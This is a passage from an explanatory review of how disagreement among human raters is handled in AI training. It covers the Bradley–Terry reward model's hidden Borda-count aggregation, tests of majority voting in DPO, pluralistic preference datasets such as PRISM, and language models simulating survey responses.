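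$$\frac{3p^2(1-p)}{3p^2(1-p)+3p(1-p)^2} = p$$

If the population divides 60/40, even a model that always predicted the popular answer would match only 60% of the majority labels on disputed posts. An accuracy of 58% could therefore be close to the best possible. The limit for HateXplain is unknown, because three votes per post are too few to show how a population would divide.

The result for individual raters is also limited because the model averages all its outputs before answering, which can cancel out the minority views it has learned. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing a jury of chosen raters, but HateXplain does not include the information about raters' backgrounds needed to choose one.

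### A competition to predict disagreement

The Learning with Disagreements competition scores predictions against all the raters' answers, not just the majority's. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round, in which 15 teams submitted predictions for up to four datasets, none of them about safety. One task was to predict the share of raters who gave each answer to an item, and the other was to predict each rater's own answer.

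The organisers scored predicted shares by Wasserstein distance for sarcasm and paraphrases, which raters had judged on numerical scales. For irony and VariErr, which have separate categories, they used Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares. The table gives the lowest error by any team, then the error from always predicting the most frequent answer or distribution in the training data. Errors in different rows are not comparable.

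| Dataset | Raters | Error on shares, best / baseline | Error on individual answers, best / baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 872 | 0.75 / 1.17 | 0.16 / 0.24 |
| Irony in nine languages | 506 | 0.42 / 0.52 | 0.29 / 0.32 |
| Paraphrases | 4 | 0.98 / 3.23 | 0.08 / 0.36 |
| VariErr | 4 | 0.23 / 0.60 | 0.12 / 0.35 |

Sorensen and Choi (2025) won both tasks overall with a language model, described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. They trained it on more than 40 datasets with varied answers, including coin flips and individual responses to the World Values Survey, and then on each competition dataset. To predict a rater's answer, they gave the model as many of that person's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second with a similar method that used ten examples per rater. The top three teams all combined their predictions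 for individuals to estimate the shares.

In Sorensen and Choi's tests, the examples from each rater greatly improved the predictions, while demographic details made almost no difference. Another team found that nationality and ethnicity helped a smaller model whose prompt had no such examples. The three best systems on the two datasets with four raters also used the raters' written explanations, which most labelling projects don't collect.

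The margins over the baseline are harder to interpret than the ranking. On irony, a baseline that always predicted the most common answer was wrong for 31.6% of the individual labels, and the winner was wrong for 28.9%. No other team did significantly better than the baseline. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of raters made irony difficult, but the improvement was larger on sarcasm, which had more raters and fewer labels from each (about 37, compared with 186 for irony). The organisers deliberately chose two simple baselines, neither of which was a classifier trained on majority labels. The competition therefore shows which methods predict disagreement best, but not how much a team would gain by switching from majority-label training.

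### Few labels and unfamiliar raters

Models of individual raters need enough examples of each person's answers. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues saw this when they applied their network to Reddit posts that 82 raters had labelled for six emotions. It beat the majority-label network on only two. Raters saw fear in just 1.6% of posts, so someone with 100 labels would have provided one or two examples of it. After the researchers removed the 29 raters with fewer than 1,000 labels, their network did better on four emotions, although the ranges of the two networks' scores still largely overlapped. Removing these raters also excluded their views from the model.

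Predicting the labels of raters who are absent from the training data is harder. The competition didn't test this, because every rater in its test data also appeared in training. Gordon and colleagues tested their model on new comments, but nearly all the raters had probably contributed training labels too, since each had judged at least 20 comments.

*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) later tested jury learning and several other models on five datasets. Jury learning was often among the second-best methods, but it did much worse on the toxicity data for which Gordon and colleagues had built it. Only 40% of the raters in this version of the toxicity data appeared in both the training and test sets, compared with at least 85% in the other datasets. Unfamiliar raters may explain part of the drop, but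 they can't explain all of it, because a new model by Xu and colleagues, which uses raters' demographics to choose between specialised parts of the network, did best on the same split. On the DICES safety data, where demographics predicted little, a language model did better than both jury learning and the new model.

To predict a new person's labels, a developer can use the crowd's label shares or collect some labels from that person. Collecting labels improved the individual predictions in PluriHarms. *L2CU* (2026) combines both approaches by grouping existing raters into profiles with similar labelling patterns, training a model for each profile and matching the new person to one of them. In its experiments, only raters with at least 20 labels in every category were used to form the profiles. Someone who calls 10% of replies unsafe would have to judge about 200 replies to qualify, but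 the raters in DIVE judged about 50 each.

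## What changes when feedback for a language model is put to a majority vote?

A classifier can give a disputed reply a probability of 0.45, but a chatbot has to answer each prompt with a single reply. Developers who train a chatbot on people's preferences therefore have to merge those preferences at some point. A standard reward model does this by giving each reply one score for all users.

### The winner depends on when the votes are merged

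Suppose 100 people compare three replies to the same prompt. Of these, 51 rank A over B over C, and 49 rank B over C over A. Everyone compares every pair, and a developer fits a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula. The best-fitting scores are about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C. (Only the gaps between scores matter, so A's can be set to 0.)

| Pair | People who prefer the first reply | Reward model's prediction |
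|---|---|---|
| A or B | 51% | 33% |
| A or C | 51% | 69% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers A to B, but the model scores B higher because the best fit matches each reply's total number of wins. B wins 149 of its 200 comparisons, A wins 102 and C wins 49. No three scores could reproduce the vote shares for all three pairs. Everyone prefers B to C, so B's score has to be far above C's, and A's score can't be close to both.

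The result changes if the developer takes a majority vote on each pair before training. A now beats both others, so the reward model ranks it first. The vote turns a 51–49 split into a unanimous preference, and the training data no longer show that nearly half the people like A least.

Neither result is a mistake, because A is the favourite of 51 people and the last choice of 49, while B is everyone's first or second choice. Choosing between them depends on whose preferences ought to count. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that developers face collective decisions like this throughout AI development and usually make them implicitly or not at all.

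### Why a reward model counts wins

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the example follows a general rule. The *Borda count*, a long-established voting rule, ranks candidates by how often voters prefer them to the other candidates. For a set of replies $\mathcal{A}$, it is

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

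where $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$, and a reply compared with itself counts as one half. Their theorem is that a Bradley–Terry reward model scores reply $a$ above reply $b$ exactly when $BC(a) > BC(b)$.

The best-fitting scores make each reply's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins against the same opponents, so ranking replies by score gives the same order as ranking them by wins. Developers often add a small penalty on large scores, which makes the predicted and actual numbers differ but doesn't change the ranking.

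The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any reply any score, and equally frequent comparisons of every pair. Real projects often collect only one comparison of two replies per prompt, so the reward model has to generalise from other prompts. In the example, A would come first if people compared A with B more than about 25 times as often as each of the other pairs. A would also win if the developer left out C, even though nobody ranks C first.

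The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 51 who favour A pretended to like B least, A would come first with 102 wins, ahead of C with 100 and B with 98. Ordinary raters seldom know how others will vote, so an organised group is more likely to try this.

### Choices do not show how much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is not available to the reward model, such as a rater's identity. They imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to favour replies that leave it out. This slightly improves the replies for most users, but some low-income students may never learn how they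 could afford college.

Collecting more comparisons would not solve this problem. Suppose half of a population gains 3 points of benefit from one reply rather than another, and the other half loses 1 point, for an average gain of 1. In a second population, half gain 1 point and half lose 3, for an average loss of 1. Both populations split 50/50 when asked to choose, so we cannot determine from the choices alone which population benefits on average.

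Standard reward models rank replies by average benefit when people's views vary around the average in the same way for every reply. This assumption is reasonable for random lapses of attention but not for the Pell Grant, which matters a great deal to some users and very little to others.

### Predicting a range of rewards

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to predict a distribution of rewards for each reply. In one version, reply $a$ has an average reward $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and the probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ is

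$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. Another version predicts the probability of each of ten reward levels.

The first version can reproduce all three shares in the example almost exactly if A has a very wide range of rewards and B and C have narrow ones. A then has a slightly higher average reward than the other two. A cautious developer could instead rank the replies by their first percentile, the reward that each exceeds 99% of the time. B then comes first and A last, even though a majority prefers A to C.

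Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training chatbots. Raters had chosen the more helpful reply in half of the data and the less harmful one in the other half. The reward model's input did not include which instruction applied. The researchers then tested the model on 187 pairs of replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. Each pair had one safe and one harmful reply.

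| Reward model | Scores the harmful reply higher | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten reward levels, ranked by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten reward levels, ranked by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking replies by the first percentile of the predicted distribution reduced the number of failures from the standard model's 47 to 25. Ranking by the distribution's average did worse than the standard model, so predicting a distribution was not enough on its own to improve safety. The distributions also helped detect conflict. In the version with averages and standard deviations, the replies accounted for 89% of the variation in rewards with helpfulness data, 77% with harmlessness data and only 53% with both.

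However, the conflict in this test was partly artificial. In the original data, the type of prompt usually revealed which instruction the raters had followed, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the comparisons under the opposite instruction. The test therefore shows that the method can detect two conflicting instructions, but doesn't show that it can detect differences in people's values. Ranking by the first percentile favours replies that few people strongly dislike. That is sensible for jailbreaks, but it could make a chatbot evasive about any contested subject.

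*DARC* (2026) uses disagreement more sparingly, selecting the reply with the least estimated disagreement when estimated scores are nearly tied. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) postpones merging people's annotations. In one of its two methods, an AI judge sees the annotations for a prompt each time it scores new replies to that prompt. The judge still has to combine conflicting annotations into one reward, so the way it weighs them is an unstated voting rule.

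### Five ways to use three ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of majority voting in preference training, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They recruited 1,095 people, nearly all living in the United States or Germany, to rate 1,761 prompt–reply pairs about gender. The replies came from a model without safety filtering, which was told to write some of them as an empathetic person or as a believer in patriarchy. Each participant rated five pairs for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". About three people rated each pair, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases.

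The researchers used the toxicity ratings to train seven small models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Their method was *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which skips the reward model and directly makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one. Its loss uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with the reward replaced by

$$s(y) = \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}$$

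where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities of reply $y$ to prompt $x$ before and during training. Skipping the reward model therefore doesn't avoid the problem of merging people's choices.

Ali and colleagues prepared the ratings in five ways. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' replies for toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change from the untrained models. The number of unanimous items is an estimate based on the overall rate of disagreement.

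| Training data | Ratings or labels | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority rating, ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Unanimous items only | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters may be "an essential safety signal".

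### Was it the disagreement that helped?

Differences in training set size could explain much of the result. The full set has about three times as many ratings as the majority set has labels, and about 20 times as many as the unanimous set. The poor result for unanimous items is therefore weak evidence about the value of agreement.

Dataset size is a less likely explanation for the gap between averaging and majority voting, because both keep one label per item. Both also remove all disagreement about an item. Averaging still did about as well as keeping every rating, so the models could improve without training on the disagreement.

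A simpler explanation is that majority voting discards information when three people use a five-point scale. If their ratings are 1, 4 and 5, there is no majority, so one rating is chosen at random as the label. Averaging uses all three ratings and gives 3 after rounding. Three people choosing at random from five options would all differ 48% of the time. Real ratings are less scattered, but ties must still have been common, especially on items with only two raters. The "majority" label for a tied item was one person's rating, which may be why majority voting did hardly better than using a single rater.

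The single-rater set is also a rough test of whether disagreement helps when the number of labels is held constant. It has as many labels as the majority set, and if the rater for each item is chosen at random, minority ratings appear in it about as often as in the full data. It reduced toxicity slightly less than the majority set did. Together, the five results are good evidence for using every rating a project has paid for, but weak evidence that disagreement itself makes a model safer.

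Another weakness is that GPT-4o-mini did all the scoring, so the results depend on one model's standard of what is toxic. Two experts checked its scores on 50 replies, with an average agreement of 85% across toxicity and emotional awareness, but a sample that small leaves a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The seven models tested were also versions without the usual safety training, so their toxicity had more room to fall than a current commercial chatbot's would.

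Lower toxicity is also different from representing more people's views. A model that politely refused every question about gender would have very low toxicity and represent nobody's opinion. A toxicity score measures none of the three aims that Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, which would need their own tests. A model might cover the range of views that people hold, answer faithfully from a requested point of view, or give each answer as often as a population does.

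### Related tests from 2026

No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the five-way comparison, but a few are relevant to parts of it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a project to make chatbots more engaging, had three raters judge each item. It trained reward models on only the unanimous items, on all labels including conflicting ones, or on one random label per item. Models trained on conflicting or random labels still did well when tested on unanimous items, so disagreement in the training data did little harm. When tested on single random labels, trained models scored almost the same as untrained ones. Testing a reward model this way could therefore hide a real improvement. The study concerned engagement, so its findings may not apply to safety.

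*RA-DPO* (2026) addresses the problem of size more directly. It selects training pairs for detecting sexism by how much raters agree, and compares them with random selections of the same size. The pairs selected by agreement rarely did better. This supports the view that Ali and colleagues' unanimous set failed because it was small, though detecting sexism is a different task from writing replies.

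Other methods change how much each comparison counts. *RA-DPO* describes one, VPO, which puts the raters' vote counts into the loss, much as soft labels do for classifiers. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree. It estimates reliability from the ratings themselves, so it could score a consistent minority as careless, as the Dawid–Skene model did with the three strict raters.

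*PLC-DPO* (2026) shows how future tests could separate these cases. It evaluates models on 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset that keeps several raters' labels for each pair. The pairs fall into three groups: unanimous, divided, and those on which the most common answer was a tie. Researchers can therefore report results for disputed pairs separately.

### Rating scales, groups and competing aims

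Ali and colleagues also compared rating scales of different lengths. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point scale, 0.225 with three points and 0.198 with two. The researchers made the shorter scales by merging answers from the original one. They also dropped neutral answers from the two-point version, so part of its disadvantage may come from having less data. The comparison between five and three points is also uncertain, because they call the difference marginal but report almost the same p-value for it (0.014) as for the difference between five and two points. One of the figures may be a misprint.

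In another experiment, the researchers trained models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 0.046. All three differences are smaller than the 0.084 difference between keeping all the ratings and taking a majority vote.

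The results do not show that one group gives better feedback. Black and conservative participants rated the same replies as more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants did. GPT-4o-mini's standard may be closer to that of White and liberal raters, which alone would make models trained on their ratings score higher. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44 for toxicity.

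The paper reports that men rated replies "18% less toxic", which is easy to misread. The figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.821, so the odds that a man gave a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than a woman's. If 50% of women agreed that a reply was toxic, about 45% of men would, and if 20% of women agreed, 17% of men would. The effect is real but modest, like many demographic effects in other datasets.

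Toxicity fell by 0.243 when the researchers trained the model on preferences about toxicity alone, but by 0.159 when they pooled these with preferences about emotional awareness. This is a case of hidden context, because the model had no information about which aim lay behind each preference. The two aims sometimes conflict, as participants also rated as toxic 20.8% of the replies they rated as emotionally aware. A different training method, GRPO, which rewards a model for replies that score above the average of several attempts, reduced toxicity by only 0.020 with the same pooled data.

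### Feedback that keeps individuals visible

Researchers can compare ways of merging feedback only if the data identify who gave each answer. Group results matter because a model can match a population overall while getting every group wrong. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose option A 80% and 20% of the time, but a model predicts 20% and 80%. Both the people and the model choose A 50% of the time overall, so the error appears only when the groups are separated.

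Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, linked feedback on language models to the people who gave it. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants first described their background and values and wrote instructions for how an AI model should behave. They then chose their own topics, though the researchers asked that some conversations be about personal values or controversial subjects. Up to four models replied to each opening message, and participants rated the replies on a slider from "terrible" to "perfect", recorded as 1 to 100.

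The slider captures some of the strength of feeling that a simple choice leaves out, though two people who feel equally strongly may give different scores. People largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed more about the importance of value alignment, where scores varied widely around an average of 54.

PRISM includes samples from Britain and the United States matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, with at least 300 people in each. The full sample is English-speaking and leans towards White, Western and educated people. Unlike DICES-350, PRISM cannot show how different people would judge the same replies, because participants wrote their own prompts.

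*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with the Community Alignment dataset, in which at least ten people judged the same replies to each of 2,582 prompts. The raters live in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The table compares the dataset with PRISM and with the Anthropic data that Siththaranjan and colleagues used.

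| | Anthropic's data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Shows who gave each answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |

Raters also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment. These explanations could help show whether two people who preferred the same reply did so for the same reason.

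### Disagreement that never reaches the data

Keeping every vote does not help if the replies raters choose between are all alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model produces only secular replies, no rater can express a preference for a faith-based one.

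To see how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Participants chose between replies to everyday prompts. For most prompts, the researchers selected three of the four replies to differ along one of two dimensions from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression. People's preferences varied widely within every country. But 21 models, answering the prompts freely in English, almost always leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as secular and as focused on self-expression as the models' lowest scores.

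Part of the difference in spread comes from the method. Each participant saw 20 of the 60 prompts, and 70% of the prompts concerned these two dimensions, so a person's score on one dimension is based on about seven choices. Someone choosing at random would get a score with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model's score is based on three times as many prompts, so chance affects it less. But chance can't explain why all 21 models leaned the same way.

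Asking a single model for "four responses that represent diverse values" made the replies much more varied. The share of sets with at least one reply expressing traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one expressing survival values rose from 30% to 53%. Zhang and colleagues then trained models on PRISM's prompts with either similar or varied replies, using GPT-4o to choose the reply closest to a given value. With similar replies, the trained models did little better than chance at expressing that value more strongly than before. This was true even with the original PRISM replies, which were too similar despite coming from 21 different models. With varied replies, the trained models succeeded about 70% to 90% of the time.

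GPT-4o both chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from varied choices, but not whether users would like the resulting chatbot. The method also relies on the model to produce a diverse range of values, so any view it leaves out will be missing from the data, no matter how many people rate the replies.

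## Can language models replace raters and survey respondents?

GPT-4 labelled much of WildGuard's training data, and some researchers hope that language models can answer opinion polls too. Whether a model can replace people depends on what it has to supply. For the chatbot reply that 55 of 100 raters call safe and 45 unsafe, a team might want the majority's verdict, the split itself, or the answer of a particular person or group. As with classifiers, a model can predict the majority's verdict correctly and still fail at the other two.

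*Posterior Twins* (2026), a paper on simulating behaviour for business decisions, tested recent models on 226 questions. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the model's distribution of answers and the real one, so lower is better.

| Model | Most common answer predicted correctly | Distance from the full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 3.99 |
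| GPT-5.4 | 74.9% | 2.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 4.19 |
| TL-Twin Alpha (specialised) | 70.5% | 1.16 |

The model with the lowest accuracy has by far the smallest distance. With 226 questions, each accuracy has a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points, so the accuracy ranking of the four general-purpose models is uncertain. TL-Twin Alpha also appears to be the paper's own model. Still, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate but differ widely in distance, so a team that chose a model by accuracy could easily pick one that is poor at estimating how answers split.

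### How researchers get answers from a model

The simplest method is to include a *persona*, a description of a person or group, in the prompt. It can be a first-person statement ("I currently reside in the South") or an instruction to answer as if the model lived there. Researchers then read the probability the model assigns to each answer, have the model choose an answer, or ask it what percentage of people would choose each one. They can also *fine-tune* the model (train it further) on past survey results.

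Ahnert and colleagues compared eight ways of getting survey answers from language models, using ten open models, four political surveys and 32 million simulated responses. Asking the model to give a percentage for each answer best matched the distribution of answers within groups. Restricting the model to the valid answers worked best overall for predicting individuals' answers. It raised the F1 score, averaged over the possible answers, by 0.15 for votes in the 2016 US election and 0.24 for votes in the 2017 German election, compared with reading the first word's probabilities. For seven Pew questions about social change, the gain of 0.015 was not statistically significant. Letting the model reason before answering did not consistently help.

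The gain was almost as large for the 2025 German election (0.22). The survey took place after most of the models had finished training, so they are unlikely to have memorised its results.

### SimBench

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, combined 20 datasets into one test of how well models predict a group's answers. The datasets include opinion polls, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality tests, ratings of jokes and the DICES safety judgements. One part of the test has 7,167 questions about broad populations, and the other has 6,343 about narrower groups such as people aged 30 to 49. The score compares the model's total variation distance from the human answers with that of a forecast that gives every answer an equal share:

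$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{TV(P,Q)}{TV(P,U)}\right)$$

where $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ the model's and $U$ the equal shares. A perfect forecast scores 100, and equal shares score 0.

Suppose people split 80/20 and a model predicts 70/30. The model is off by 0.10 and a guess of equal shares is off by 0.30, so the model scores 67. If people split 55/45 and the model predicts 65/35, it is again off by 0.10, but the equal-shares guess is off by only 0.05, so the model scores −100. To avoid such swings, Hu and colleagues divide by the average error of the equal-shares guess over the whole dataset. If that average is 0.30, both predictions score 67.

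Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest of the 45 models, with 40.8, followed by GPT-4.1 with 34.6 and DeepSeek-R1 with 34.5. Ten models scored below 0, meaning that their predictions were less accurate than assuming every answer was equally popular. Claude's predictions were an average distance of 0.19 from the human answers, compared with 0.35 for equal shares. Hu and colleagues describe the best model's predictions as closer to equal shares than to the human answers, but the score cannot show this because it does not measure how far the predictions are from equal shares.

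A score of 100 is also unattainable in practice. One dataset, for example, has about ten answers per question. If the population splits 60/40, even a forecast of exactly 60/40 would differ from the shares among ten people by 0.12 on average.

Larger models did better, but extra reasoning did not help. Claude's score fell slightly, to 39.5, when it could reason first. Even the best models often did worse than predicting equal shares for every answer on questions about manipulative attitudes, belief in conspiracy theories and the funniness of jokes. Hu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes it harder for models to express views that developers discourage. That could explain the results on the first two topics, but it less obviously explains the results on jokes.

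They also compared 13 *base models*, which have learned only to continue text, with versions trained to follow instructions. Instruction training improved scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed. The advantage was smaller on questions where people were more divided, and the base models did better on the most divided ones. For a question with two answers, the two kinds of model scored about equally when people split 76/24.

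Hu and colleagues attribute this to instruction training, which rewards a single best answer and so makes models too certain. They estimate that this excess certainty lowers scores by 1.7 points on average, while the training's other effects raise them by 6.5. But the base models' advantage on divided questions does not show that they can predict where people disagree. The best base model scored only 15.9 overall, and a model that spreads its probabilities evenly will score well whenever people are evenly split, even if it has learned little about their opinions.

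### Do models reproduce disagreement about safety?

In 2024, Rajiv Movva, Pang Wei Koh and Emma Pierson compared GPT-4's safety ratings with the human ratings in DICES-350. GPT-4's ratings correlated more strongly with the average human rating (0.59) than the median rater's did (0.51). But GPT-4 could not predict which conversations one demographic group would find more unsafe than another. The dataset's 350 conversations were too few to show whether GPT-4 agreed more with some groups than with others.

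SimBench includes 500 questions from DICES-990, for which a model must predict what shares of crowd workers would answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" when asked if the chatbot's last reply was unsafe. Using a regression that allows for differences between models and for how divided people were, Hu and colleagues estimated that the total variation distance between predicted and actual shares was about 0.07 larger on DICES than on OpinionQA, but 0.03 smaller than on a survey of African countries. Safety judgements were harder to predict than American opinion polls, though not unusually hard. These estimates pool strong models with weak ones.

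In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested newer models on hate speech. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category, then compared these probabilities with the raters' votes. They also tried keeping only each model's top category. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the votes, which is 0 for a perfect match.

| Model | Hate speech: top category only | Hate speech: all probabilities | Opinion in news: top category only | Opinion in news: all probabilities |
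|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.293 | 0.268 | 0.294 | 0.157 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.232 | 0.178 | 0.259 | 0.130 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.332 | 0.280 | 0.303 | 0.162 |

In every case, the models' full probabilities were closer to the human votes than their labels alone, so a team that stores only the label loses information about disagreement. The improvement was about half for news sentences but only 9% to 23% for hate speech. Part of that difference may come from the human data. Each news sentence had five ratings, while some hate-speech comments had only two, and two votes can only show a split of 0, 50 or 100%. Even on news, when a model labelled a sentence a mixture of fact and opinion, its confidence had no clear relation to how many people agreed.

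### Simulated people who are too alike

Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, used GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to simulate 4,277 participants in 15 social-science experiments. Researchers often report the result of such an experiment as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups:

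$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

If one wording of a question produces an average rating of 3.4, another produces 3.0, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, then $d$ is 0.4. If a model gets both averages right but its simulated ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.2, then $d$ is 2, which is five times as large only because the simulated people hardly disagree.

The three models got the direction of the effect right in about four-fifths of cases, but their effect sizes were off by 1.3 to 3.9 on average. In one comparison, each model gave the same answer for every simulated participant.

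Ye and colleagues built a model called Chiron by fine-tuning a Qwen model to match the averages and standard deviations published for 63 other experiments. Chiron had an average error of 0.22 and got the direction right in 90.5% of cases. It produced no significant effect in 14 of the comparisons where the human study had found none, while the three general models and the original Qwen model did so in only two to five. But Chiron reproduced only 20 of the real effects, compared with 29 to 31 for the others.

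Some of the uniformity in the general models' answers may come from the method, which required them to answer as one participant at a time. Ahnert and colleagues and Hu and colleagues got better distributions by asking models for percentages. Ye and colleagues' comparison shows that simulating a crowd person by person is unreliable, but it may understate how well the same models can estimate differences between people.

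Giving a model a persona can make members of a group look more alike, and groups look more different from each other, than they are. For example, the model in the GlobalOpinionQA test overshot when it answered as a Russian. SimBench's results are consistent with such stereotyping. Its five best models scored 1.3 to 4.6 points lower when they had to predict a particular group's answers instead of the general population's. The loss was 9.9 points for groups defined by how religious they were and 1.2 points for groups defined by gender. However, Hu and colleagues chose the questions on which groups differed most, so the usual loss is probably smaller. A model could also score lower because it missed a real difference between groups, not because it exaggerated one.

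### Training on past surveys

Training models on survey data addresses these errors directly. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built SubPOP, a dataset that includes 3,229 Pew questions with the answers of different US groups. They trained models to reproduce each group's distribution of answers by minimising KL divergence, much as a classifier learns from soft labels. SubPOP also includes 133 questions from the General Social Survey, to test whether the training carries over to a survey run by another organisation. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance for Llama-3-70B and two reference points.

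| Prediction | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Prompt telling the model to answer as if it belonged to the group | 0.209 | 0.247 |
| Prompt giving the group as the answer to an earlier question | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another sample of real respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Changing only how the prompt described the group made the model less accurate than assuming equal shares. The better prompt closed 27% of the gap between equal shares and a real sample, and fine-tuning closed about 60%. The fine-tuned model's error was still about three times that of a fresh sample of people.

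A much simpler adjustment is to divide a model's raw scores by a constant, called the *temperature*, which can spread its probabilities more evenly without teaching it anything about opinions. In Jo's tests of a small Llama model on OpinionQA, the best single temperature reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.17. Fine-tuning reduced it to 0.13 on unseen questions, so just making the model less certain achieved more than half of that improvement. Jo also found that training on one topic helped with another only if the two were related, such as politics and trust in institutions. A version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its ability to write creatively.

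*AlignSurvey* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests more of the survey process through four tasks: inferring an interviewee's background, continuing an interview, predicting attitudes and answering a questionnaire. The central dataset has 161 interviews and 1,679 questionnaires. GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a person's attitude was positive, neutral or negative 38% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from random guessing. With a few examples in the prompt, it reached 43%. Three small models that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned reached 55% to 57%.

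The results for groups are less favourable to fine-tuning. With examples in its prompt, the original Qwen2.5-7B was closer to the groups' real distributions (a distance of 0.372) than the fine-tuned version was (0.385). The Llama model's distance also rose slightly, from 0.447 to 0.458. With only 36 group-level test cases, these differences may be due to chance, but there is no sign that fine-tuning matched the groups' distributions better than a few examples in the prompt did.

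Chiron's lead over other models shrank on unfamiliar material. It correctly predicted individuals' answers 52% of the time in 25 areas covered by its training, about 10 points better than the best of the other models. In four areas left out of that training, it was right 39% of the time and led by 2 points.

### Is the model better than the data used to train it?

A team with enough survey data to fine-tune a model could report those data instead. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2025) is unusual in comparing these two options. It uses small random samples from five large surveys to estimate each full survey's results for people of different backgrounds. The table gives average Wasserstein distances with Qwen3-32B.

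| Estimate | Distance from the full survey |
|---|---|
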